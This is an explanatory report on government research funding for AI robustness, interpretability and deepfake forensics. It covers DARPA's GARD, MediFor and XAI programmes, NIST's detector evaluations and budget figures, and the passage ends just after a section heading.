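# Government research funding for AI robustness, interpretability and synthetic-media forensics

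## What governments fund and how the money reaches a laboratory

Since 2016, governments have paid universities, companies and public laboratories to study three problems with artificial intelligence. Robustness research deals with systems that fail when someone tampers with them, interpretability research with systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and synthetic-media forensics with forged or machine-made images, sound and video. The United States has the longest public record of such programmes, and Britain, the European Union, Canada and several Asian governments also run them.

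Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs, training data or surroundings change, whether by accident or through an attack. The standard example is a stop sign with stickers on it, which a human driver still recognises at once. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, cited a case in which a self-driving car's software classified an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, so a real car would have accelerated through the junction (DARPA, 2019). DARPA used the example to introduce GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a four-year programme on defences against such attacks.

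Interpretability covers methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Programmes before about 2020 called this aim "explainable AI". Without such methods, a bank's model might refuse someone a loan and neither the applicant nor the bank could tell which facts in the application led to the refusal, or what change would reverse it. Many current methods show only that an item such as a postcode was correlated with the decision. In *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university research teams, DARPA asked for evidence of which mechanism inside the model caused the result, in a form that someone else can test.

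Synthetic-media forensics searches for methods to tell whether a person or a machine manipulated or generated an image, recording, video or text, and where it came from. A party to a lawsuit might offer a video of a conversation that the other side says never took place. The video may be a deepfake, a realistic recording of a person or event that someone made or altered with AI. The court can then use a detector, software that scores how likely the file is to be fake. Because a detector is itself an AI system, forensics also needs research on robustness, since a forger can attack the detector, and on interpretability, since a judge will want to know the reason for its score.

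### Why public money, and the case against it

The official argument for government funding starts with weak commercial incentives. Military and intelligence users need systems that work where lives depend on them, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification. Few other customers ask for all three, and DARPA concluded that the resulting research problems stay "underfunded and under-explored" because they have no immediate commercial payoff.

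A second argument is that whoever pays for a good test set or a general defence captures only part of its value, because the laboratory's competitors can also use it once it is published. The *Innovation Lightbulb* on AI leadership from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, traces machine learning, neural networks and computer vision to publicly funded research that companies later turned into products. A later CSIS note under the same title, on the 2027 budget, argues that private capital cannot replace public spending on basic research. The history is sound, but it covers decades when few companies had the means or the motive to do this research, and the largest AI companies now have plenty of both.

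One objection to government funding is that companies would pay for this research anyway. In a paper on AI research, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, described a market dominated by rich, research-heavy firms such as OpenAI and Google (SCSP, 2024). A firm whose model fails in public loses customers, so it has its own reasons to make the model robust and to find out how it works. The White House has moved some way towards this view. According to Boston University's *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities* (2025), the administration increasingly looks to industry for applied research and commercialisation in its research memorandum for 2027. Even DARPA presents its newest programme as a complement to company work, and hopes to lower the risk enough for companies to invest in the same questions.

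The objection is strongest when the company paying for the research also bears the loss from a failure, as with the robustness of its own products. It is much weaker for forensics, because a forged video harms the person it shows and the court that believes it, while the firm that sold the generator may lose nothing. It is also weak for independent testing, since a company gains little by publishing its own failures. Public and private work also overlap more than either side suggests. Intel led one of the GARD research teams with public money, and Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that some of the programme's algorithms came out of work with researchers at Google. The question of whether public money still adds much to what companies spend became pressing in 2025 and 2026, when the United States redirected its funding.

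### From an act of Congress to a working tool

Congress permits or orders a research programme through an authorisation, one of the two kinds of law on which US research funding depends. The main civilian example is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. It directed the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund AI research and education, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Defence research goes through its own yearly round. A Senate subcommittee took evidence on the 2027 request on 19 May 2026, as transcribed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

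An authorisation may name a sum, but the agency cannot spend it until Congress passes an appropriation. The Congressional Research Service counts research money in 9 of the 12 regular appropriations bills, so no single committee votes on AI research as a single item. Research money sometimes also comes through supplemental bills or the stopgap laws called continuing resolutions.

The US budget process is slow. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the steps for one agency. NIST sends its request to the Department of Commerce, which sends its own to the White House budget office. The President sends a budget to Congress, committees in both chambers revise it, and the President signs the result. Work on three fiscal years overlaps, so in 2026 NIST was planning how to spend that year's money while Congress worked on the 2027 budget and officials prepared the 2028 request.

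The amounts can change a great deal between the President's request and the final appropriation. The President's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed deep cuts to research agencies, but Congress largely preserved their core funding, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' summary *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress finished the appropriations at the end of January 2026, four months into the fiscal year.

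The Pentagon divides its research money into numbered budget lines. Congress receives the full list every year with the President's budget. The latest is *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), from the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Defense Department. A line can be very broad, such as 0601101E, through which DARPA funds basic research across many sciences. *Defense Research Sciences*, an entry in HigherGov's commercial database of government spending, describes that line. To find a single programme, a reader has to go to the justification books that accompany the budget. DefenseScoop found $10 million for GARD in the books for fiscal 2024 and nothing in the request for 2025, because the programme was ending.

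The agency then publishes a broad agency announcement, a public call in which it describes a research problem and lets applicants propose the method. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) is typical. DARPA posted it on 12 February and invited optional abstracts of up to five pages by 26 February. It would reply to each abstract by either expressing interest or explaining why it discouraged a full proposal. Full proposals, with a technical volume of up to 25 pages and a separate cost volume, were due at noon on 11 April, a little over eight weeks after the announcement was posted.

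DARPA listed its review criteria in order of importance: scientific and technical merit, contribution to the agency's mission, and realistic costs. Reviewers judged each proposal on its own because no two teams proposed the same work. A good review did not guarantee money, since DARPA could fund all, some or none of the proposals, or only part of one, depending on its priorities and the funds available.

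DARPA calls the winners performers. It told applicants to assume a start on 1 December 2019, less than ten months after the call. Intel (2020) announced in April 2020 that it would lead a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology in what it called a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. Companies and agencies often describe awards this loosely, which is one reason outsiders have trouble adding them up.

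Testing ran alongside the research, but DARPA kept the two separate. Without such a separation, a team can pick an attack that its own defence happens to stop. One performer would build a testbed, a shared software environment for trying attacks against defences, and no organisation that won any of the research on defences could also win the testbed. A government evaluator, whom DARPA chose outside the call, would design and run the test scenarios, with reviews twice a year.

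The last step is transition, in which an agency, company or community takes over a result and maintains it. DARPA (2021) released GARD's testbed, datasets and tools as open source in December 2021, midway through the programme. DefenseScoop reported that by March 2024, five years after the call, the tools were also going to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use.

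### Who controls the work and who owns the results

An agency can pay for the same research in several legal forms. DARPA offered four of them for GARD: procurement contract, grant, cooperative agreement and "other transaction". Applicants could state a preference, but only the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, could decide which to use. Agencies can also use prizes and cooperative research and development agreements, which GARD did not offer. The table shows the usual pattern for all six, though individual awards vary.

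| Form | Speed | Government control | Ownership of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Months of review, then little to negotiate | Low once work begins | Recipient owns them; government may use them |
| Cooperative agreement | Like a grant, plus talks about the agency's part | Agency staff take a substantial part in the work | As for a grant |
| Procurement contract | Often slow: purchasing rules and cost checks apply | High: the agency buys defined work and can enforce delivery | Performer usually owns them; government use rights depend partly on who paid |
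| Other transaction | Potentially fast: most purchasing rules do not apply | Depends on the deal, often through milestones | Open to negotiation |
| Prize | Quick to enter; payment only after a result | Sponsor sets the goal and the test, entrants choose the method | Entrant usually keeps them |
| Cooperative research agreement, no federal payment | No funding competition, but terms take time | Both sides agree a work plan | Each side normally keeps its own inventions; the partner may license the laboratory's |

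All GARD applicants faced the same deadline, so any difference in speed between types of award had to arise after selection. A company seeking a procurement contract might have to certify its cost data, show that its accounting system was adequate and, for a proposal of $700,000 or more, prepare a plan for using small businesses as subcontractors. An applicant for an other transaction had to be a "nontraditional" defence contractor, team up with one, or pay a third of the cost itself. Congress created other transactions to attract firms that avoid ordinary defence contracts, and these conditions favour such firms.

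Other transactions carry fewer rules, but DARPA still supervised the work closely. It preferred to make fixed payments for milestones tied to technical measurements, so a team that missed its targets could go unpaid. It also required every GARD performer, whatever the form of award, to submit quarterly technical reports and monthly financial reports and to join a monthly call with the programme manager. A university researcher on a DARPA grant therefore works under much closer supervision than one on a typical NSF grant.

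Performers owned the data and software they developed and could use them commercially. The government also acquired rights to use them, and DARPA wanted these to be at least "government purpose rights", which let agencies and their contractors use the material for government work but not for commerce. Under a procurement contract, these would normally become unlimited rights after five years. If an applicant listed no restrictions, DARPA would assume the government had unlimited rights from the start. DARPA also expected the testbed to be open source and planned no limits on publishing fundamental research.

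DARPA does not always offer so many types of award. Its call for SABER, a later AI programme, listed only procurement contracts and other transactions, leaving out the two types that academic researchers know best.

### What each agency is for

DARPA works through programmes with a fixed term, a numerical goal and one manager in charge. GARD had 48 months in three phases. The manager has wide authority but may not stay to the end. Hava Siegelmann was the technical contact for the 2019 call, while DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists Bruce Draper as project lead. The model suits a problem that someone can state precisely and measure within a few years. Its weakness is that the funding ends on schedule whether or not anybody has taken over the tools.

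The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, applies the same model for the intelligence agencies. Its managers run fixed-term programmes with independent tests, on problems that matter to analysts. At NSF, by contrast, researchers, mostly at universities, propose their own questions, and other scientists review them. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, part of its 2026 budget request, presents the agency's long support for AI research as the groundwork for the technology's present uses. Peer review lets NSF fund new ideas before anyone can write a programme goal for them, but separate grants seldom lead to one tested tool.

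NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, works on measurement and standards. In these fields, it runs evaluations, prepares test data and publishes guidance that others may adopt. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates the most advanced American and foreign models and, according to the House Science Committee, is responsible for making voluntary agreements with AI companies. NIST has far less to spend on AI than NSF or DARPA, but it has influence because other agencies and companies use its measurements.

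### Why nobody can total the spending

The latest official figures for federal AI research, from May 2026, are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The council, which coordinates science policy across the government, reports work that is mainly about AI separately from the AI share of work in other categories, such as robotics or data analysis, so a total has to include both.

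| US$ million, fiscal year | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly AI | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| AI share of other categories | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
| **All reported AI research** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |
| of which NSF | 824.9 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| of which DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| of which NIST | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.1 |

The last column is the President's request. Since Congress largely rejected the cuts to core research for 2026, actual spending is probably higher.

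None of this gives a figure for robustness, interpretability or forensics. The council mentions interpretability and adversarial attacks when it describes work on the "security and resilience" of AI systems, but it gives no amount for them, and it does not mention media forensics. An earlier document, the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), has a table that marks 11 of the 21 agencies as having some effort on AI safety and security. The table does not show the size of each effort, so an agency with a single small project gets the same mark as DARPA.

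The budget tables have no row for IARPA, although the council lists it as a participating agency, and the totals cover only unclassified work. These omissions matter here because intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to study forged media and sabotaged models.

The categories are also ambiguous. NITRD, the interagency office that collects the figures, counts research on security flaws specific to AI as AI research but puts general cybersecurity elsewhere. A project on forged video could plausibly fall under machine vision, cybersecurity or data analysis, depending on who classifies it. The office's older series gives $2,977.5 million for 2024, plus $35.7 million in supplemental funds, which is about $900 million less than the council's later figure for the same year. A trend line combining the older and newer series would show growth that may only reflect a change in counting.

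Adding up individual programmes is more reliable, but it gives only a minimum. For a sense of scale, the $10 million request for GARD in 2024 equals about 3 per cent of the AI research that DARPA reported that year, and about a quarter of one per cent of the federal total.

### How evaluators score a detector

Many of the programmes report results as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad item, such as a fake image, a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every bad item above every good one has an AUC of 1.0.

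Take a detector that scores two fakes at 0.9 and 0.4, and two real images at 0.6 and 0.2. Each fake can be paired with each real image, which makes four pairs. The fake at 0.9 beats both real images. The fake at 0.4 beats the real image at 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.6. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. In general, with ties counting as half:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of fakes × number of real items)

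To use a detector, someone has to choose a threshold and treat every file that scores above it as fake. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector in the example catches one of the two fakes and flags no real images. At 0.5 it still catches one fake but also flags one real image, and at 0.3 it catches both fakes and flags the same real image. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real items wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, which gives the measure its name, is again 0.75 here.

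A high AUC shows only how well a detector performs on the files in the test. Evaluators therefore often use sequestered data, which performers never see, so that nobody can tune a detector to the answers. Even then, a new generator may produce fakes unlike any in the test, and the score does not measure how well the detector would catch them.

AUC also doesn't account for how rare fakes are in practice. Suppose that, at its chosen threshold, a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real files. If an office runs it on 1,010 files, of which 10 are fake, it flags 9 fakes and 50 real files, so about five out of every six flagged files are real.

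## The first programmes, 2016 to 2021: image forensics and explainable AI

DARPA asked for research on forged images in *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), about two years before the word "deepfake" came into use. Work began in 2016, and in 2017 DARPA started a second programme, Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), for people who had to act on the output of systems they could not understand. Both programmes had ended by the end of 2021. Evaluators could check the scores from MediFor's detectors against known answers, because someone had made the forgeries on purpose. XAI's researchers had no known answers to check explanations against, and they spent much of their time working out how to tell good explanations from bad ones.

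### Three ways to catch a forged picture

The US government used to rely on imagery from its own collection systems, so analysts knew where a picture came from. Phones and digital cameras changed that. According to DARPA's public page on its *MediFor* programme, anyone can take and share pictures instantly, and even unskilled users can alter them convincingly. Existing forensic tools did not scale, and each dealt with only part of the problem. DARPA wanted a single platform that would find a manipulation automatically, describe how the forger had made it, and help an analyst decide whether to use the picture.

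DARPA divided the programme's checks into digital, physical and semantic integrity. Digital integrity concerns the pixels. Small differences between the light-sensitive cells of a camera leave a faint pattern in every picture it takes. If a forger pastes in a face from another photograph, the pattern breaks at the edge of the face. DARPA also planned to use "media fingerprinting" to search large collections for other pictures from the same device, according to its budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017).

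Physical integrity concerns whether the scene is physically consistent. Two people side by side in the sun, for example, should cast shadows in compatible directions. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI*, Matt Turek, who managed MediFor in its later years, gave the example of a moving boat, which should leave a realistic wake.

A semantic integrity check compares a picture with facts from outside it. In the programme's work on weather, researchers collected photographs with reliable records of time and place, looked up the weather for each one, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels alone. An analyst can then compare the network's estimate for a photograph with the weather records for its claimed place and date. If the network estimates hot, humid weather and the records show a cold, dry day, the caption is probably false.

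Turek argued that a forger would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to pass all three kinds of check at once. That is plausible for an edited photograph, where every change risks leaving a trace. It doesn't hold for a real photograph with a false caption, which passes the digital and physical checks because nobody has altered it, so only the semantic check can help. DiSPARITY, one of the funded projects, covered this case as "image repurposing", according to *DISCOVER*, a project page from the Italian image-processing group GRIP-UNINA. DiSPARITY also worked on splicing, where a forger pastes part of one picture into another, and copy-move, where the forger duplicates part of a picture within itself, often to hide something.

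Other teams looked at the history of a file. Purdue University's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics* describes a group from seven universities that set out to check whether an image or video was consistent and to reconstruct how it had evolved from its source. Such a history can matter more than a verdict of "fake", because newspapers crop and brighten photographs every day and an analyst needs to distinguish a routine change, such as adjusting the contrast, from one that alters the content, such as removing a tank.

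### From many scores to one

Each MediFor tool gave a file an integrity score, and a low score suggested manipulation. Separate algorithms then combined the scores into one. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Turek said that the scores let users prioritise the most doubtful files, and that one prototype ran in the cloud to sort media in bulk.

Fusing the scores from several tools is harder than averaging them. Suppose that three tools rate a picture's authenticity at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average of 0.63 looks passable, but the tool that returned 0.1 may have found an impossible shadow, which is enough on its own to show that the picture is fake. A better rule weights each tool by how often it has been right about similar files. However, the weights have to come from known forgeries, so the rule can miss a new kind of forgery even when one of the tools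 has detected it.

DARPA also wanted the fused result to depend on what the user meant to do with the picture. In its budget plans for 2018, it aimed to determine whether a manipulation made an image "unsuitable for an intended application", and for 2019 it planned separate measures of integrity for different government users and missions. A brightened photograph of a car park can still be used to count cars, but may be unreliable for estimating the time of day.

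Using an error-prone detector to sort files is sensible because an analyst still looks at a file before anyone acts on it. Turek compared the tools to spam filters and said that technical solutions "don't solve the entirety of the problem", which also needed policy and a more sceptical public.

### Recognising a person by the way they move

The programme's best-known method for detecting face swaps analysed how the person in the video moved and made almost no use of pixel-level evidence. In a face swap, software lays a public figure's face over that of an actor performing on camera, but the movements are still the actor's.

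MediFor researchers modelled how particular people move their heads and facial muscles. They measured these movements in genuine footage of a speaker and built software that compares them with those in a suspect video. For example, a president might habitually tilt their head while frowning, and an impersonator who copied the voice and words could easily miss this. DARPA intended the tool for "high-profile individuals", including the President.

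This approach should remain useful for longer than a search for pixel errors, because an improved generator produces a more convincing face without changing how the actor behaves. But it needs plenty of genuine footage of the person, so it cannot protect a private citizen with only a few holiday videos. If a forger alters only the mouth in a real speech, the speaker's own head movements remain, leaving much less evidence of forgery. A generator could also learn to imitate a person's mannerisms from the same public footage.

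### What MediFor cost

DARPA's budget documents and the Congressional Research Service together give a figure for each of the programme's first five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | US$ million | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 17.0 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2017 | 19.1 | Reported after the year ended |
| 2018 | 28.9 | Planned during the year |
| 2019 | 17.5 | Reported as received |
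| 2020 | 5.3 | Reported as received |

The sum is about $88 million. The true total may differ by several million, because the 2018 figure is planned spending and DARPA's plans for MediFor tended to be too high. The agency expected to spend $22.5 million in 2017 and spent $19.1 million. It asked for $23.0 million for 2019, and the programme received $17.5 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). DARPA said it asked for less for 2019 because development was winding down and the work was shifting to tests for the agencies that might adopt the tools.

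The programme's end date is also slightly uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2021) puts it in fiscal 2021, while Turek said the programme had "largely ended" the previous year. He was speaking about a year after its successor began.

### How NIST tested the detectors

NIST tested the detectors that DARPA funded, running a Media Forensics Challenge for the programme's teams every year from 2017 to 2020. Haiying Guan, who later led the work, described its methods in a January 2025 briefing (Guan, in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)*).

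A good test needs forgeries whose full history the evaluator knows. NIST considered it nearly impossible to reconstruct that history for a picture found online, because nobody can be certain which tool the forger used or what the original looked like. A data team that had no part in building the detectors therefore made the forgeries. As its editors worked, journaling software recorded each operation and kept the original, the intermediate versions and a mask marking the altered pixels. To save money, the team also used scripts to make more forgeries. To imitate a determined forger, it compressed the finished picture, ran software that hides forensic traces, or recaptured the image with another camera.

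The collection grew quickly, from 1,200 images for the programme's start in 2016 to more than 16,000 in just the part of the 2019 test that NIST later opened to the public. NIST also added tasks beyond detecting and locating manipulation. These tested whether systems could determine if a photograph came from a given camera, if it showed a claimed event such as the Boston Marathon, and which other pictures it derived from.

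NIST scored detection by AUC and by the share of manipulated files a system catches when it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones. The second measure, on which random guessing would score 5 per cent, is closer to what an office would experience.

For finding the altered area, NIST compared the system's map with the true mask, pixel by pixel, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). With TP for altered pixels correctly marked, TN for genuine pixels correctly left alone, FP for genuine pixels wrongly marked and FN for altered pixels missed:

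MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

In an image of 100 pixels, 10 of them altered, a system that marks 10 pixels and gets 8 right has TP = 8, FP = 2, FN = 2 and TN = 88. Its MCC is 700 ÷ 900, or 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. Simple accuracy would be a poor measure here, because a system that marks nothing labels 90 per cent of the pixels correctly. NIST gives that system an MCC of 0. NIST's headline figure still slightly overstates performance, because the scoring software picks the best threshold for each image separately using the correct answer, which an analyst with a real case does not have.

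### What outsiders scored

As MediFor wound down, NIST opened the tests to anyone, including former MediFor teams, as the Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC). It released data from August 2020 and did not pay participants. Entrants received the test files without the answers, ran their systems on their own computers and sent NIST the scores their systems produced. The project's website, *Open Media Forensics Challenge*, lists the results. The table gives the best entry for each task in every year that has one.

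| Task | Year of entry | Best AUC | Caught when flagging 5% of genuine files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images | 2020 | 0.616 | 7% |
| Manipulated images | 2021 | 0.994 | 97% |
| Deepfake images | 2021 | 0.690 | 21% |
| Deepfake images | 2024 | 0.578 | 6% |
| Deepfake videos | 2022 | 0.513 | 4% |
| Deepfake videos | 2024 | 0.817 | 60% |
| Images with a hidden message | 2022 | 0.526 | 2% |

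The score of 0.994 came from a company called Mayachitra and is hard to interpret. The images had already been used in the 2019 challenge, and a near-perfect score on a two-year-old test set is weaker evidence than the same score on new images. The only other team to enter the task never scored above 0.616, so no second result suggested that the problem was solved.

The deepfake results were much worse. The test images dated from 2018, when generators were crude by later standards, yet the best system in 2021 caught about a fifth of them at the 5 per cent setting. Ten of the 19 entries scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate real images as more suspicious than fake ones. The lowest score was 0.359, and that system would have done better with its answers reversed. A score that far below chance suggests that the system had learned a real difference between the two groups of images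 but matched it to the wrong label, as might happen when the test images differ from the training images.

The 2024 video result, from a team called CERTH-ITI-MEVER, is only partly progress. The system ran on 118 videos from the 2018 collection, so the team had six years of hindsight, and with so small a set, a few lucky or unlucky cases would change the score. The result provides almost no evidence of how the system would perform on videos from 2024 generators.

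Few teams took part. Only six team names appear on the leaderboards, and two of the tasks, on spliced images and manipulated video, drew no entries. Guan counted more than 800 people and 200 organisations involved over the years, but that figure includes organisers and everyone who received the data. Preparing a system for someone else's test takes weeks of work, and few groups did it without DARPA contracts. This supports the argument that independent testing depends on public money, although private competitions with large prizes could also attract entrants.

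### Forgeries the detectors had not seen

MediFor's designers knew that a detector trained on one set of manipulations might miss new ones. In 2018 they added images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators of the time. A GAN consists of two neural networks, one trained to produce fakes and the other to detect them, and each improves in response to the other. This makes forensics harder, because a forger can use a published detector as the second network and train a generator to defeat it.

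Guan concluded from the whole series that scores depend heavily on the data and the task, so a laboratory's report on its own system may not predict how well it works elsewhere. Performance may also fall when new manipulations appear, when someone resizes or compresses a file, or when a forger uses software to remove traces, and Guan saw "considerable room for improvement".

The yearly results cannot show how large the drop was because NIST made the test sets harder each year. A lower score in a later year could reflect a worse detector, harder images or both, and Guan warned against comparing the years directly. A clean measurement would vary only the type of forgery. NIST's software allowed something close to this because it could score a system on one kind of editing operation at a time.

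DARPA's next step was Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which added questions of source and intent. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* attributes this step to the realisation that technical traces do not always reveal the most dangerous manipulations. NIST has since moved to newer deepfake tests of its own.

### XAI and its bet on accuracy

DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, three years after neural networks had begun to beat older methods at recognising images. Older systems followed written rules and could print out their steps. Neural networks worked far better, but they stored their knowledge as millions of numbers that a reader could not interpret. DARPA published its call for proposals in August 2016, and 11 research teams began work on explainable systems in May 2017. A twelfth team studied the psychology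 of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

The XAI programme aimed to help people who use the output of AI systems. For example, an intelligence analyst might get an alert from software that has searched large amounts of data, and have to decide whether it is worth a day's work. In the programme update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017), who created XAI, listed what such a user would want to ask, including why the system had not done something else, when it fails, and how to correct an error.

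DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks were the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, were easy to read but usually less accurate. DARPA hoped research could make accurate models easier to explain and improve the accuracy of readable ones, so that a future buyer could choose a suitable balance.

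By the end, the programme's managers thought the tension was weaker than they had assumed. Some teams found that training a system to give explanations made it more accurate. One reason may be that the explanation adds information. A network trained only on the label "woodpecker" can rely on the tree trunk behind the bird, but if it must also mention the red patch on the head, it has to learn what the bird looks like. The managers said that much work remained to find out when training on explanations improves accuracy.

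### Three kinds of explanation

The most familiar product of this period is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's answer. In its simplest form, the software takes the model's score for an answer, such as "dog", and calculates how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For pixel *i*, with value *x*ᵢ, and score *S*, the brightness of the map is:

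*M*ᵢ = |∂*S* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

Another version needs no access to the model's internals. The software covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. After many trials, it highlights the areas that lowered the score most when covered.

Other teams built models that people could read directly. Some used probability models with a structure simple enough to inspect, and others modelled cause and effect. One approach took systems that learn by trial and error, such as game-playing programs, and turned their behaviour into a diagram of states and transitions that a person could follow. A related technique keeps the opaque model and fits a simpler, readable one to its outputs. The simpler model is only an approximation, so it can be wrong in the unusual cases where a user most needs an explanation.

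A third approach was to explain a model's conclusions by example. In a method called Bayesian teaching, the software searches the training data for a few cases that would be most likely to lead a person to the same conclusion as the model. A doctor who wonders why a system classified a scan as abnormal would see earlier scans that led to that result. People find this natural; doctors, for example, already reason from past patients. But the doctor may notice a different similarity from the one the model used.

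### The psychology team

Computer scientists had often judged explanations by whether they looked reasonable to other computer scientists. DARPA assigned specialists to evaluate them. According to Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, the developer teams built models and explanations, while the psychology team applied existing theories of explanation to help the evaluator design a fair test.

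The team was asked to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation, turn it into a computer model that predicts how well an explanation will work, and check the model against the programme's results. It completed the summary but failed to build the predictive model, which the managers later called "a bridge too far". Instead, it produced descriptive models of how a person takes in an explanation, forms a picture of the system and acts on it. These were useful for planning experiments, but developers couldn't use them to predict which of two explanations would help more, so every new explanation still had to be tested on people.

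DARPA also changed the evaluation plan. It had meant to give all the teams one of two shared problems, in data analysis or in the control of autonomous machines, and compare the results. Instead, it let the teams choose their own problems, which varied widely. Eric Vorm's evaluation group at the Naval Research Laboratory then built a system that graded each experiment on its task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The grading probably raised the quality of the studies, but without shared problems XAI lacked a common test, the best feature of MediFor, and had no ranking of methods.

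### When explanations helped

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, many through online marketplaces for small paid tasks. These numbers are large for research of this kind, but most participants were not analysts or military operators, and people doing a short task for a small fee have little reason to study an explanation closely.

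DARPA's stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" a system, which includes recognising when it is wrong. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases. A user who always accepts its answer will be right 80 times, however good the explanations are. To do better, the user must catch some of the 20 errors. If explanations lead the user to overrule 10 of the wrong answers and, by mistake, 4 of the right ones, the user will be right 86 times. If they only make the user more confident in the system, the result cannot rise above 80, and a user who had been catching errors will do worse.

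The programme managers' final conclusions fit this arithmetic. Users generally preferred a system that explained itself. Explanations improved their performance mainly when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and were especially useful when the system was wrong or the case unusual. Explanations could also hinder users, because reading them takes effort and a complicated one can take up more attention than it saves.

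In one group of experiments, researchers gave people saliency maps, explanations of the rewards an AI system expected from each action, both or neither. They wanted people to be able to say when they would let the system decide for them. Some combinations had clear strengths, but none was best overall. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that users trusted a system more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself. This finding does not show whether those users also made better decisions.

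A later experiment from outside the programme shows a clearer gap between how helpful people find explanations and how well they perform with them. *Are model explanations useful in practice* (AIhub, 2023) describes a study, conducted with the peer-review expert Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, of how conference organisers match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Participants standing in for the organisers did a simplified version of the task, and some of them saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods. Most of this group believed the highlights had helped, but they made statistically worse decisions. The result may not carry over to experts, but it shows that asking users whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out.

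### Can a saliency map mislead?

Critics of saliency maps argue that a map can look convincing and still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what the model did. A map that outlines a bird persuades the viewer that the model relied on the bird, but simple edge-detection software would also outline the bird without using any information about the model.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned numbers in trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erased the effect of training, so a faithful map should have changed beyond recognition. Maps from some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, barely changed and still traced the object. Maps based on plain gradients, like the formula above, did change.

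Defenders of saliency maps can point out that some methods passed the experiment and others failed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the choice of task had distorted the original test. Using simple tasks they designed, they showed that some of the earlier conclusions may have reflected the images more than the methods. Defenders can also argue that the maps are useful in practice. An engineer who sees a map highlight the corner of an X-ray where the hospital prints its name can cover that corner and run the model again. If the diagnosis changes, the engineer has found a serious fault, even though the map was only a hint.

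The practical defence is stronger, but it works for engineers, who can run the second experiment. The analyst DARPA had in mind has no time to test the map before deciding whether to believe the alert, so a map that looks right for the wrong reasons is worse than no map.

Interpretability research has since moved towards the engineer's way of working. Researchers now put more effort into finding the components inside a model that carry a concept, then altering them to see whether the output changes as predicted. XAI funded some early work of this kind. In one project on image generators, researchers identified units associated with trees, switched them off, and saw trees vanish from the generated scenes. Later researchers applied the same logic to language models, which hardly figured in XAI's plans. The main audience also shifted from the user of a single decision to the developers and auditors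 who judge a whole system. In 2026 DARPA requested evidence of mechanism, which goes well beyond what the highlighted pictures of 2017 could offer.

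## Congress assigns the work to civilian agencies, 2019 to 2024

DARPA designed MediFor and XAI for military and intelligence analysts and paid for them out of the defence budget. From December 2019, Congress passed laws that gave other agencies duties in the same fields. The first law dealt with the intelligence agencies, and the later ones mainly with NSF and NIST. Some of the laws authorised money for the work, while others required agencies to fund it from their existing budgets.

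### What Congress ordered

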